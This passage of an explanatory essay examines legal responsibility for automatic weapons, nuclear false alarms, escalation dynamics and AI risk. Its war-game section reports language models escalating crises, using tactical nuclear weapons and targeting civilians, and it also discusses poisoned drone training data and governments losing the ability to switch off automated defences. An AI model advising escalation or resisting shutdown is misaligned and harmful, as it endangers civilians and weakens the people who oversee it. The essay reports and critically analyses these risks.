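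A machine has no beliefs, so the relevant belief must be the officials' confidence, when they switched it on, that it would judge correctly. To show that this confidence was reasonable, Deeks would expect a state to train the system on enough good data, test it under realistic conditions, and hold a legal review of the weapon. She adds checks that states might resist, such as hiring friendly hackers to attack the system, setting it against a rival machine, and requiring very high confidence in its performance. Ideally, states would accept that reasonableness already includes these checks. If they do not, she proposes a higher standard of "abundance of caution".

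There is a good argument for her higher standard. Milanovic's excuse is for on-the-spot reactions that leave no time to deliberate. Rogers had a few minutes at most, but the designers of an automatic shield have months or years. It would be odd to give them the benefit of a rule that exists because a captain could not stop to think. However, if machines can hardly meet the standard, a government might keep a human crew that makes more mistakes, because the law excuses a crew more readily. Courts could avoid that by considering whether the machine was more accurate than the people it replaced.

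Buchan asks whether a state must intend to use force before it can break the ban on force in Article 2(4). Most scholars think so, though they may mean different things by intent. Suppose the coastal state built its shield to shoot at its neighbour's missiles. The table shows how three mistakes would count under each view, leaving aside any plea of self-defence.

| What breaks the ban | Shield hits the neighbour's airliner | Shield hits a third country's airliner | Faulty wiring launches a missile that lands abroad |
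|---|---|---|---|
| Intending to hit that target | No breach | No breach | No breach |
| Intending force against that country | Breach | No breach | No breach |
| Intending to use force at all | Breach | Breach | No breach |
| Causing foreseeable harm | Breach | Breach | Breach, if the fault was foreseeable |

Buchan defends the view in the last row, which lawyers call objective responsibility. Under this view, a state can be responsible without being at fault, but only if it caused the harm and a reasonable state in its position could have foreseen it. He argues mainly on practical grounds that a country whose airliner has been destroyed needs the same protection whether or not anyone meant to destroy it, and that proving what a foreign government intended is very difficult. He adds that AI will make unintended harm more common.

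His evidence from what states do is suggestive at best. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because their map did not show that the embassy had moved three years earlier. China called the attack a blatant breach of international law "whether deliberate or not", which fits objective responsibility, but it did not mention the ban on force by name. Australia and New Zealand say they look at the intended or reasonably expected effects of a cyber operation, and the African Union refers to expected effects. Those statements concern operations that a state chose to launch against a network, which are quite different from an automatic defence misreading a radar track.

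Buchan and Deeks differ less in practice than they appear to. Buchan holds a state responsible for foreseeable harm even if it took every reasonable precaution. For example, a state that hides a computer virus inside another country's nuclear plant would be responsible if a technician accidentally let it out, even if the state had tried to contain it. But he also treats interference with a thoroughly tested system as unforeseeable, so good testing helps a state under either account. Buchan asks whether unintended harm counts as a use of force, while Deeks mainly asks the later question of whether a state that wrongly thought it was under attack can still claim self-defence. A court could therefore agree with Buchan about the coastal shield and then let the state argue that its mistake was reasonable.

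That argument would probably fail. The officers knew that a silent transponder is weak evidence, and they left the shield on automatic beside a civil air route. The American argument in 1988 was stronger, at least if one considers only Rogers's conduct. But the claim was against the United States, which had sent him to sea under guidance that presumed every aircraft from Iran to be an enemy. It had also given him screens that did not show altitude and a single civil-band radio that could take an hour to retune to air traffic control. A claim against a state can challenge unreasonable arrangements like these even if the captain acted reasonably under them.

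### A flawed defence system

Deeks applies her standard to a hypothetical fleet of armed underwater drones. State A keeps them at sea indefinitely, ready to fire missiles at the source of any attack. It has put them through its normal tests, both during development and under realistic conditions. Two warships of State B then sail through A's coastal waters, which international law allows if they pass peacefully. The drones malfunction, misclassify this as an imminent attack and sink both ships.

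Under strict liability, A has clearly broken the law. Under objective reasonableness, it may not have, if its precautions were good and the drones' error was comparable to one a reasonable person might have made. Deeks puts the burden of proof on A and expects a reasonable state to switch the drones off afterwards and retest them. Under an abundance of caution standard, A would very probably be responsible, because hostile testing and a demand for very high confidence should have exposed the fault.

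The middle verdict seems too lenient on A. Foreign warships pass through coastal waters all the time, so a test that did not include them was hardly realistic, and one that did should have revealed the problem. The burden of proof could matter more than the standard. Developers sometimes cannot explain why a machine-learning system went wrong, so B might never succeed if it had to prove negligence. Here A has to prove that it was careful, so it bears the risk of using a machine it does not understand.

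### Force majeure and a poisoned system

The Articles list several excuses for a state that has broken a rule, including consent and distress, but not honest mistake. Lawyers therefore try to fit mistakes into the rule on self-defence. The owner of an automatic system is most likely to be tempted by force majeure, in Article 23. It covers an irresistible force or an unforeseen event beyond the state's control that makes it materially impossible to keep an obligation. A typical example is a storm that blows a military aircraft across a border.

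Under Article 23, a state cannot plead force majeure if its own conduct helped to cause the situation or if it accepted the risk of it. Both exceptions apply to the coastal shield, because the state wrote the conditions and chose the automatic mode knowing that the shield would sometimes be wrong. It was also possible to spare the airliner, since the officers could have required the operator's approval for each shot. If owners of automatic weapons could plead force majeure whenever the weapons surprised them, the owners of the least predictable weapons would have the best excuse.

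The plea is more plausible when an enemy has tampered with the machine. In another of Deeks's cases, State B secretly corrupts the data used to train State A's drones, so that they detect threats that do not exist. The drones misidentify a cruise ship from State C, with 1,000 passengers, as a warship about to attack, and fire at the ship and at a naval headquarters on C's territory.

The timing of the sabotage matters. If B corrupted the data before A tested the drones, A is probably responsible, because reasonable security should have kept B out and reasonable tests should have shown the damage. If B broke in after the tests and A's security was sound, A could argue that it had met the standard of care, or plead force majeure. Deeks reports the reply that anyone who deploys such weapons should expect hackers. Buchan would ask whether this particular interference was foreseeable. A highly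 sophisticated or unprecedented attack would break the chain of causation between A and the deaths, but a method that had already worked on the same drones would not.

B's legal position is uncertain. Corrupting data is not obviously a use of force, and Deeks thinks it might be only unlawful interference in A's affairs. The case against B is stronger if it could foresee that the drones would fire at somebody. Buchan is more definite about a related case, in which a state tricks a drone into misidentifying its targets, and holds that state responsible because any reasonable state would expect the drone to attack. This seems right for B too, because B could have disabled the drones, which is much less dangerous than making them detect enemies everywhere.

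Meanwhile C has lost a ship and has to decide whether it is at war. Deeks advises A to contact C at once and perhaps to open its records to C's investigators. If C believes A's explanation, it has no need to strike back in self-defence. Most governments would be reluctant to show a neighbour how their weapons work, but refusing could lead to more missile strikes.

### What the state owes

A responsible state must end the wrongful conduct and make full reparation. It must restore what it can and pay for the rest, and it may also have to give satisfaction, for example by admitting the breach or apologising. A court can reduce the sum if the victim's negligence contributed to the damage, so Crowe's complaints about Iranian air traffic control might have had some legal effect here. A state with a valid excuse may still have to compensate for material loss, a question Article 27 leaves open. Deeks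 thinks the owner of the malfunctioning drones might owe money even though it had acted reasonably.

In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranians who died on Flight 655. The payment was *ex gratia*, made as a favour rather than a debt, and the United States neither admitted legal liability nor formally apologised, according to The Black Vault, an archive of declassified documents. The average per Iranian victim must have been higher than the archive's figure of $213,103.45 per passenger, which comes from dividing the sum among all 290 people aboard, including those from other countries.

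A settlement like this gets money to families without a long argument about the standard of care. It also leaves the law as vague as before. After eight years, the families still had no official statement that anyone had done wrong.

### Why a court may find nobody guilty

War crimes law applies to individuals and usually requires a guilty mind. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, a person generally has to act with intent and knowledge. They must want the consequences of the act or be aware that those consequences will follow in the ordinary course of events. Knowing that a shield might one day hit an airliner is not enough. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness for some attacks on civilians, so a commander who kept using a battery that had repeatedly hit civilian aircraft would be more likely to be convicted there. In the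 invented case, there was no armed conflict when the shield fired, so the strike could not be a war crime.

Command responsibility offers a limited way round this. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, a military commander is guilty if forces under the commander's effective control commit crimes, and the commander knew or should have known and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. "Should have known" is close to negligence and much easier to prove than intent. But a machine cannot commit a crime, so the doctrine applies only if a human subordinate did, for example an operator who recognised an airliner and let the shield fire anyway. A court could then look at superiors who had ignored earlier reports about that operator.

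Ordinary criminal law has fewer gaps of this kind. In January 2020 an Iranian air-defence crew near Tehran mistook a Ukrainian airliner for a cruise missile and shot it down, killing all 176 people aboard. An Iranian military court later sentenced the battery's commander to thirteen years in prison and nine others to shorter terms. But such trials depend on the state that fired, which may prefer to blame a junior officer or nobody. After the Vincennes inquiry, General Crist gave one officer an administrative censure. US Department of Defense papers show that Crowe recommended withdrawing it and the defense secretary did so. No one was ultimately disciplined, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, though the navy promised better displays and psychological testing for Aegis operators.

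Kevin Jon Heller, a scholar of international criminal law, argues that autonomous weapons do not create a special gap in accountability, because soldiers also kill civilians by mistake and the law rarely punishes them for it. Machines have no fear or anger to distort their judgement, so they might make fewer such mistakes. A 2025 reply to Heller argues that the gap arises because people have little or no control over what the weapon does, which makes it hard to convict them of anything.

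Flight 655 partly supports Heller. A human captain gave the order, 290 people died, and nobody was tried. But investigators could question Rogers and his crew and work out who had misread which number. With an automatic shield, they may have only a setting to examine, which somebody approved years earlier for aircraft in general. Mistaken shots often went unpunished before, but automation moves the decisions worth investigating further from the deaths, and criminal law is worst at finding a guilty mind in decisions that remote.

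### The Pentagon's rules on human control

Rules on human control are meant to prevent these cases, or at least to ensure that somebody was in charge. The best-known national example is the American policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, whose 25 January 2023 text requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate". Officials defend this as flexibility, since the right amount of judgement for a torpedo may be wrong for a missile shield. A revision that the president ordered in June 2026 was due in early September, so these details may change.

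Under the 2023 text, senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Several defensive systems are exempt. They include weapons with a human on the loop that protect crewed bases, ships or vehicles from sudden or overwhelming attack, provided they fire at objects such as missiles and not at people. Phalanx on a warship is one example. The 2023 text extended the exemption to weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles and vessels. Exempt weapons still need testing and must comply with the law of war.

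It makes sense to treat a gun that protects its own ship more leniently than one that searches for targets. A system that defends a whole coast fits the exemption much less well, because more civilians pass through the area it covers. The directive is also an internal policy, so a president can rewrite it and a foreign family cannot sue under it.

### The search for an international rule

Governments have discussed a common rule on autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. In September 2026 its expert group agreed on elements for a possible instrument. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the text describes what an autonomous weapon is, affirms that compliance with the law requires human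 control and judgement, and restricts systems that cannot comply. References to predictability, reliability, traceability and ethics disappeared after Russia, the United States and others insisted on cuts.

The convention's review conference ended in Geneva early on 21 November 2026. It gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, Anews reports. The conference used the word "develop" in the mandate because some delegations would not accept "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. About 100 countries had wanted binding rules soon. But the convention's 128 members decide by consensus, and the United States, Russia and Israel were opposed, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*.

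Supporters of a treaty say national promises are too easy to change and the technology is moving faster than diplomacy. Brazil and six other countries proposed immediate negotiations on an instrument that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict others. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a ban on unpredictable weapons and on those that target people directly.

Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports that the American and Russian governments prefer national guidelines, and that in September Washington also sought flexibility on human judgement. Opponents of new rules can point out that humanitarian law already covers these weapons. In earlier rounds, American officials also argued that more precise machines could spare civilians. A less principled reason is that countries with the technology are "reluctant to have their hands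 tied", according to Head Topics' *UN states agree to develop rules on lethal autonomous weapons*.

The argument from existing law is correct but limited, because that law leaves many questions about machines unsettled, including the standard of care, which Deeks had to piece together. A binding agreement could settle some of them. It is less clear whether it would protect many airliners if the main producers of these weapons refused to join.

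The expert group did not publish its September text, according to Watson's *Uno erzielt Fortschritt bei Einschränkung von «Killer-Robotern»* (2026), so it is hard to say exactly what the emerging rules would mean for missile shields already in service. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) describes an autonomous weapon as one that attacks on the basis of sensor data and predefined target characteristics, with or without AI. Phalanx in automatic mode clearly fits that description, but it would probably remain legal. It can comply with humanitarian law when it fires at missiles over open sea, and even the Red Cross would restrict rather than ban weapons that are predictable and do not target people. Systems such as Patriot are a harder case because they can also shoot at crewed aircraft.

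Human Rights Watch reports that the final September text covers only international humanitarian law, while earlier drafts covered international law as a whole. This limit matters more for the coastal state, because humanitarian law governs armed conflict and there was none on the night the shield destroyed the airliner. A similar instrument might therefore not apply to the shot at all.

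## How automatic defences could endanger humanity as a whole

Automatic defences could contribute to a disaster in which most of the dead lived in countries that had no part in the conflict, and no governments were left to handle compensation claims like those made by the families of airline passengers. A false alarm could lead to a nuclear launch, or two countries' systems could set each other off. Governments could also come to rely on automatic defences so heavily that they could no longer switch them off.

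### Four false alarms

On 9 November 1979, data from a simulated Soviet missile attack appeared on the live screens at NORAD's headquarters. According to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*, the data ran for three minutes, and NORAD needed eight minutes to become confident that there was no attack. Ten fighters took off, and so did the aircraft from which a president would direct a nuclear war, though the president was not aboard. The alarm ended when officers saw that the warning satellites and radars had detected no launches.

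The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) quotes a memoir by Robert Gates, who later became defense secretary. According to Gates, national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski was told by telephone that 2,200 missiles were on their way, and was about to call President Carter when he learned it was a false alarm. Gates heard the story second-hand, and historians have since questioned it. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, read about the false alarm and complained to Carter that there should be no errors in such matters.

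Two more false alarms followed in June 1980. NORAD's computers regularly sent other headquarters a message giving the number of missiles detected, normally 000. On 3 June a failing chip, worth 46 cents, replaced some of the zeros with 2s, so the message reported 2 submarine-launched missiles and then 200. According to a declassified account from the National Security Archive, bomber crews went on alert and started their engines, though no bomber taxied or took off. Once again, the sensors showed nothing unusual. Engineers changed the program to detect the error, but it did not do so promptly when the error recurred on 6 June, and the crews started their engines again.

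Officials disagreed about how dangerous this had been. Defense Secretary Harold Brown warned Carter to expect more false alerts, but said the people reading the data left "no chance" of an irretrievable step. GAO, which audits the government for Congress, testified in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". It put the cost of correcting the chip, the test procedures and the facilities at more than $16 million. GAO's 1981 report *NORAD's Missile Warning System* had blamed poor management and an attempt to adapt inadequate computers to the job.

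On 26 September 1983 a new Soviet satellite system reported that several missiles had left the United States. According to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, the satellites watched the edge of the Earth so that natural phenomena would be less likely to be mistaken for missiles. But sunlight reflecting off high clouds near the equinox was apparently mistaken for them. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm to be false. The Arms Control Association says he refused to pass the alert to Moscow, reasoning that nobody starts a war with only five missiles. According to Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, he looked for visual confirmation and then told the higher command centre that the alarm was false.

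Even if Petrov had confirmed the alarm, a launch would have required several more steps. Podvig explains that in peacetime the Soviet forces physically could not carry out a launch order. The leaders first had to agree in a conference call to send a preliminary command, which connected the system. The General Staff would then normally wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before anyone ordered a launch. Petrov's judgement mattered, but the evidence does not show that he alone prevented a nuclear war, as is popularly claimed.

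On 25 January 1995, Russian radars detected a research rocket launched from Norway. Podvig's *Reducing the risk of accidental launch* (2005) notes that Russia never officially disclosed what happened next. The alarm seems to have gone all the way up the chain of command before the military identified the rocket as harmless. PONARS Eurasia's *Could Norway Trigger a Nuclear War?* finds little hard evidence for some people's fear that an automatic system like Perimeter could have launched missiles by itself that day.

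A machine could have made some of the checks that ended these alarms. In 1979 and 1980, officers compared a computer's warning with data from the sensors, which software can also do. In 1983, however, Petrov doubted the alarm partly because an attack with only five missiles made no sense, and nobody had programmed the software to consider that.

### How often the checks can fail

Suppose that serious false alarms occur at random, on average *a* times a year, and that each has a chance *q* of getting past every check and causing a launch. Mistaken launches then occur on average *aq* times a year, and the chance of at least one in *T* years is

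1 − exp(−*aqT*),

where exp(*x*) means the number *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power *x*. With one serious alarm every ten years (*a* = 0.1) and a period of 50 years, the results are as follows.

| Chance that all checks fail (*q*) | Chance of a mistaken launch in 50 years |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99% |
| 0.1 | 39% |
| 0.01 | 5% |
| 0.001 | 0.5% |

These figures are illustrative, and experts dispute the real ones. The value of *a* depends on which alarms count as serious. Another declassified paper from the National Security Archive mentions 50 to 60 Soviet test launches a year. Duty officers quickly dismissed most of them, but a few led bomber crews to go on alert or start engines. Counting every such precaution gives a much higher *a* than counting only the four famous cases, though probably a lower *q*. The Soviet record is also fragmentary and rests mostly on memoirs and interviews.

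The value of *q*, the chance that a false alarm causes a launch, is even harder to estimate, because no false alarm has ever caused one. This record is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Even if *q* were one half, there would be a 1 in 16 chance that four independent alarms caused no launch. Soviet designers wanted an unauthorised launch to be about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid, but having that target doesn't show that they met it.

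The checks may also work less well when they are most needed. Scott Sagan, a political scientist who has studied these accidents, argues that officers might have reacted more strongly if the alarms had come during a confrontation with Moscow. If *q* were 0.001 in calm periods and 0.1 in a crisis, and one alarm in twenty came during a crisis, crises would account for more than 80 per cent of the risk. Bruce Blair, the former launch officer, thought that plans to launch while under attack had weakened the older safeguard of waiting for proof.

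Automating retaliation would not necessarily raise *q* to 1, since the machine could wait for several independent sensors to agree. But such a machine would be very difficult to test. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* points out that no current simulation can capture the whole nuclear command system during a real crisis.

The added risk has to be weighed against any gain in deterrence. If *a* is 0.1 and automation raises *q* from 0.01 to 0.1, the chance of a mistaken launch rises from about 0.1 per cent a year to about 1 per cent. If a mistaken launch would do as much harm as a deliberate attack, automation has to reduce the yearly chance of a deliberate attack by about 0.9 percentage points to offset this increase. If that chance was only 0.5 per cent before automation, even perfect deterrence would not offset it.

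A government can often avoid this extra risk by protecting its weapons instead, for example by putting them in submarines. Horowitz (2026) expects nuclear-armed states to be less likely to adopt AI in dangerous ways if they are confident they could still strike back. The states most tempted to automate would therefore be those with the most vulnerable forces, and probably not those with the best warning systems.

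### When two systems set each other off

After the false alarms of 1980, reporters asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might see American forces going on alert and respond in kind, starting a chain reaction. An official would not rule it out, and said he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones. People would have had to take each step in 1980, whereas automatic systems could take the same steps before anyone noticed.

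In Deeks's third hypothetical case, State A's armed underwater drones detect State B's drones just outside A's territorial sea. A's drones move closer and use active sonar, which sends out pulses of sound, to identify them. B's drones treat the sonar as hostile and jam it with noise. A's drones treat the jamming as hostile and fire warning shots. B's drones, which fire missiles at anything that shoots towards them, then sink all of A's drones. Both states had tested their drones, but neither had tested them against another country's machines.

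Each of these rules could look reasonable on its own. The American navy, for example, does not regard warning shots as a use of force. Deeks suggests that a decade ago both states might have pleaded force majeure, but so many navies now use underwater drones that both states should have foreseen an encounter like this. Hostile testing and a higher threshold for responding would reduce the danger. In Deeks's case nobody dies and state A loses only machines, but the greater danger comes afterwards, if A's government concludes that B has attacked and sends in crewed warships.

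A simple model shows when such an exchange stays small. Suppose that each shot provokes *g* further shots on average. One initial shot leads to *g* more, those lead to *g*² more, and so on. The expected total, including the first, is

1 + *g* + *g*² + *g*³ + … = 1 / (1 − *g*)

as long as *g* is below 1. If *g* is 0.5, the expected total is 2 shots; if it is 0.9, the total is 10, and if it is 0.99, the total is 100. When *g* reaches 1, the sum has no limit. Some exchanges would still end early by chance. With a *g* of 1.5 and a typical random spread around that average, about 42 per cent of exchanges would die out by themselves. The rest would continue until the weapons ran out or somebody intervened.

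The number of systems matters as much as how readily each one fires. If several systems watch the same sea, and each has a 1 in 10 chance of firing in response to any shot it detects, five of them give a *g* of 0.5 and nine give 0.9. A tenth brings *g* to 1 and removes the limit, although it is no more likely to fire than the others. An ally that tested only its own system would find nothing wrong with it.

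The model leaves out how severe each response is. Ten warning shots matter less than one missile at a capital, and inadvertent escalation usually involves replies that become more violent as well as more numerous. It also leaves out people who interrupt the exchange. If each system had to wait for a human decision after its first shot, the automatic chain would end there.

Financial markets had a chain reaction of this sort on 6 May 2010. In September, the two main American market regulators reported that a large investor had used an algorithm to sell 75,000 futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The algorithm set its pace by trading volume, regardless of price. Other firms' programs bought the contracts and rapidly sold them to one another, which increased the volume, so the algorithm sold faster. In 14 seconds these programs traded more than 27,000 contracts, while their combined holdings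 grew by only about 200. Share prices fell steeply within minutes, though economists still dispute how much of the crash the sale caused.

The exchange's software then stopped trading in the contract for five seconds, and prices began to recover. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades. The pause worked because one exchange controlled all access to that market. No one has such authority over two rival navies, and a sinking, unlike a trade, cannot be reversed. Governments could still agree on rules for their machines, such as a minimum distance or a compulsory delay. The United States and the Soviet Union made a similar agreement for crewed ships in 1972 to limit dangerous manoeuvres at sea.

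### War games with AI models

Armed forces have also begun to test large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, as planners and advisers. Their advice could affect how readily a government returns fire, even though the models do not operate missile batteries. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) summarises an experiment by Rivera and colleagues in which five models each ran simulated crises among eight countries over 14 days. The countries could choose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to nuclear attack. All the models escalated at first, and none had calmed the crisis by the end.

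In February 2026 Kenneth Payne of King's College London published a study of three newer models that played one another in 21 simulated nuclear crises. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in about 95 per cent of the games. Full-scale nuclear attacks were rare, but no model gave way, even when it was losing badly.

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that we can learn little about real launches from such games, because no government is likely to let a model decide on one. It sees the danger in arms races, miscalculation and the speed of machines, which could lead people to choose war. That is a good reason not to treat the 95 per cent figure as a forecast. But a leader who asks a model for options during a crisis may be given the same kind of moves that the model made in the game.

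*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) examined how three models chose targets in 90 simulated crises. Each model attacked civilian objects in between 16.7 and 66.7 per cent of its games. The average score for expected harm to civilians rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones, so a short test before deployment could miss the worst behaviour. Llama 3.1 chose an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per game, compared with 0.90 for Gemini 2.5, so the choice of supplier could affect how many civilians die.

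Simple changes to a model's settings or instructions can reduce escalation. Elbaum and Panter repeated the earlier experiment with a small model that had little safety training. Each action had a score, from −2 for steps such as peace talks to 60 for nuclear escalation, and the average score per country was 6.37 without any changes. Lowering the model's "temperature", a setting that controls how random its answers are, reduced the average by 48 per cent, to 3.33. Asking the model to list ways of calming the crisis before it acted reduced the average by 57 per cent, to 2.76, and eliminated nuclear attacks. Giving the model a 50-word summary of research on escalation reduced the average by only 8 per cent.

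They conclude that it is too early to call for restricting these models in national security. Their results show that some of the aggression in earlier games came from careless set-up. But they tested only one model, starting from a neutral situation, with ten runs for each change. Even with the improvements, the crises were more serious on the last day than on the first. If fewer than 50 extra words can more than halve escalation, a badly worded instruction might increase it just as easily. All the models in these experiments are older than the best ones available in late 2026, so each new model needs its own tests.

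### Losing the power to stop

Governments could also lose control without any single accident. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, imagine countries that trade less and guard their borders with millions of drones. During negotiations, leaders look tough by tightening their defence policies and writing them into the drones' software. One drone crosses a line, the automatic response crosses another, and the fighting spreads. Leaders who want to loosen the rules find it technically difficult and fear looking weak. The conflict becomes a world war that kills almost everyone, and the machines keep fighting even as their countries die out.

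Critch and Tsimerman offer this scenario as a possibility to avoid, not as a forecast. Its final stage is the least convincing, because drones need fuel, spare parts and ammunition, which a collapsing country could hardly keep supplying. The politics of its middle stages are much more plausible. Legislatures already find it hard to recall troops without looking weak, and a leader who relaxed an automatic defence during a crisis would also be accused of weakness.

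A government can lose the practical ability to take back control of its defences while it still has the legal right to do so. If it dismisses its human air-defence crews, switching off the machines leaves it with no air defence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes a sequence in which people hand over important authority, gradually lose meaningful influence, and finally lose every realistic way to regain it. The paper stresses that delegation alone doesn't prove that this is happening, since people may still be able to overrule, replace or redesign the system. A government could test whether it can still take back control by switching off its automatic defences for a few days each year and seeing whether its crews can manage.

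The engineer K. Eric Drexler described an extreme form of automatic defence in *Engines of Creation* (1986). He feared microscopic machines that could copy themselves and spread like bacteria, and he proposed "active shields" made of equally small machines that would find and destroy the dangerous ones, much as an immune system destroys germs. Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, objected in *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* (Wired, 2000) that such a shield could develop something like an autoimmune disease and attack the living world it was supposed to protect. The inventor Ray Kurzweil replied that people are better off with an immune system even though autoimmune diseases exist.

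Kurzweil is right that a defence can be worth having even if it sometimes harms what it protects. But an autoimmune disease affects one patient at a time, while everybody would depend on the same planetary shield. Evolution also tested immune systems on countless animals, most of which died. Nobody has built the machines that Drexler feared or the shields against them. In 2004 Drexler and Chris Phoenix argued that molecular manufacturing would not need self-copying machines, which removes much of the reason for a shield.

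Joy worries about a defence that nobody can test safely before relying on it. The software engineer David Parnas had already raised this problem for missile shields. In 1985 he resigned from a panel that advised the Pentagon on computing for President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, a planned shield against Soviet nuclear missiles. In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, he argued that engineers make large programs reliable mainly by using them and correcting the errors they find. Simulations would cover only the attacks that designers had imagined, so the shield's software would get its first realistic test in a full nuclear attack, against unfamiliar decoys and tactics, while the enemy was destroying parts of the network. The battle would end before programmers could correct anything.

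Other experts answered that designers could divide the shield into loosely connected parts and test each part separately. Parnas doubted that this would solve the problem, because the parts would still have to work together during an attack. His argument applies less to Patriot, Aegis and Iron Dome, which have fired at real missiles many times and whose makers have learned from their mistakes. It still applies to a shield against hundreds of nuclear missiles, such as the full version of Golden Dome. Modern tools can prove that a program meets its specification, but not that the specification describes the attack that will come.

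### Shields and the temptation to strike first

An untested shield can also make other countries more dangerous, because a rival cannot safely assume that it will fail, even though its owner cannot fully rely on it. In one of the policy briefs that Erskine collected, Benjamin Zala argues that missile defences, precise conventional missiles and anti-satellite weapons make nuclear deterrence more fragile and signals in a crisis harder to interpret.

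A strong shield makes a first strike more attractive. As AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* explains, a country with a good missile defence does not have to destroy all of its enemy's weapons. Suppose the enemy has 400 warheads and a surprise attack would destroy 90 per cent of them. The enemy could fire the remaining 40 in reply, but if the attacker's shield stops 80 per cent of those, only 8 get through. Without the shield, the attacker would have to destroy 98 per cent of the warheads to achieve the same result. If the enemy fired all 400 first, 80 would get through, even if the shield worked just as well against the larger attack.

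The shield is therefore most useful to an owner who attacks first, so a rival may fear a first strike whatever the owner intends. The rival can build more missiles or prepare to launch on warning, and preparing to launch on warning makes false alarms more dangerous. Podvig (2006), in *Reducing the Risk of an Accidental Launch*, argues that limiting each side to about 500 warheads on high alert would not reduce the risk of an accidental launch, because Russia's forces would remain about as vulnerable to a first strike as before.

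AI could add to these fears by helping to find mobile launchers and submarines. Erskine and Miller think AI is unlikely to make a disarming strike possible in the foreseeable future, but warn that leaders might become unsure whether their forces would survive one. Zala thinks software that detects unusual patterns could also help a state protect its weapons and make it more confident that they would survive. He recommends that governments use AI to verify arms control agreements and to plan how forces could evade an attack, but limit what they do with AI-assisted warnings.

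### People who never agreed to the risk

Most victims of a nuclear war might live far from the fighting. Smoke from burning cities could rise high into the atmosphere, block sunlight for years and ruin harvests, an effect scientists call nuclear winter. In 2022 Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in *Nature Food* that a nuclear war between India and Pakistan could kill more than 2 billion people, and one between the United States and Russia more than 5 billion. Hunger would cause most of these deaths within about two years. In the larger war, the weapons themselves would kill about 360 million.

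Scientists disagree about these estimates. The number of deaths depends on how much soot rises, and Xia and colleagues considered amounts from 5 million to 150 million tonnes, assuming that countries would stop trading food. In 2018, a team at Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan and found that much less soot would reach the upper atmosphere than earlier studies had predicted. A 2025 review by the US National Academies found large uncertainties, from how much would burn to how societies would respond. Even the highest estimate does not imply extinction, because more than a billion people would survive the famine.

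If these estimates are roughly right, a state that automates part of its nuclear defence endangers people in other countries who, unlike its own citizens, could not vote for or against the government that made the decision. If automation raised the yearly chance of a war that would kill 2 billion of these people by only 1 in 100,000, it would add 20,000 expected deaths a year.

People constantly impose small risks on strangers, for example by driving, and banning all such risks would make ordinary life impossible. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed in 2003 that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable if it is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Traffic can pass this test because most people endangered by cars also benefit from transport. A defender of nuclear deterrence can say that it passes too, because it prevents wars that would also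 hurt the Zambian farmer. This is a serious argument for deterrence in general, but it gives little support to automation that adds accidents and hardly any deterrence.

Compensation would be useless to people who had starved, so a state's main duties come before any harm occurs. The International Court of Justice confirmed in 1996 that states must ensure that activities under their control respect the environment of other states. A nuclear-armed state should at least keep every check that barely weakens its deterrent, and tell other countries enough about its safeguards for them to judge the risk. It could also help pay for food reserves that would last through several failed harvests. These measures would not mean that other countries had consented to the risk. More than seventy countries have joined a treaty that bans nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has.

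### How automation could make a crisis safer

Giving up automatic defences would have drawbacks too. Interceptors have saved lives in Israel and elsewhere, and a government that has lost few people may feel less pressure to hit back. A small shield could also stop a missile that another country had launched by mistake. A shield with five interceptors would do little to help its owner survive 40 warheads fired in retaliation, so it should frighten rivals much less than a large shield. However, its owner would find it hard to convince them that it will stay small.

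Keeping people in charge doesn't guarantee restraint. Human leaders brought about the Cuban Missile Crisis, and in November 1983 some Soviet officials may have mistaken a NATO exercise, Able Archer, for preparations to attack. Erskine and Miller remark that it matters which humans are in the loop.

Nicholas Wheeler and Marcus Holmes, in another of the briefs that Erskine collected, think AI could help leaders show restraint. They want leaders to consider that an opponent may be acting out of fear, and that the leaders' own actions may have caused that fear. AI might search large amounts of past and current data and find patterns that support this interpretation when tired advisers see only aggression. Wheeler and Holmes explored the idea through thought experiments about the Cuban missile crisis and Able Archer. They also warn that leaders who rely too much on data may neglect the personal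 contact that builds trust. According to the summary of their paper in Scimex's *Could AI help us navigate a nuclear missile crisis?*, AI should complement human judgement, not replace it.

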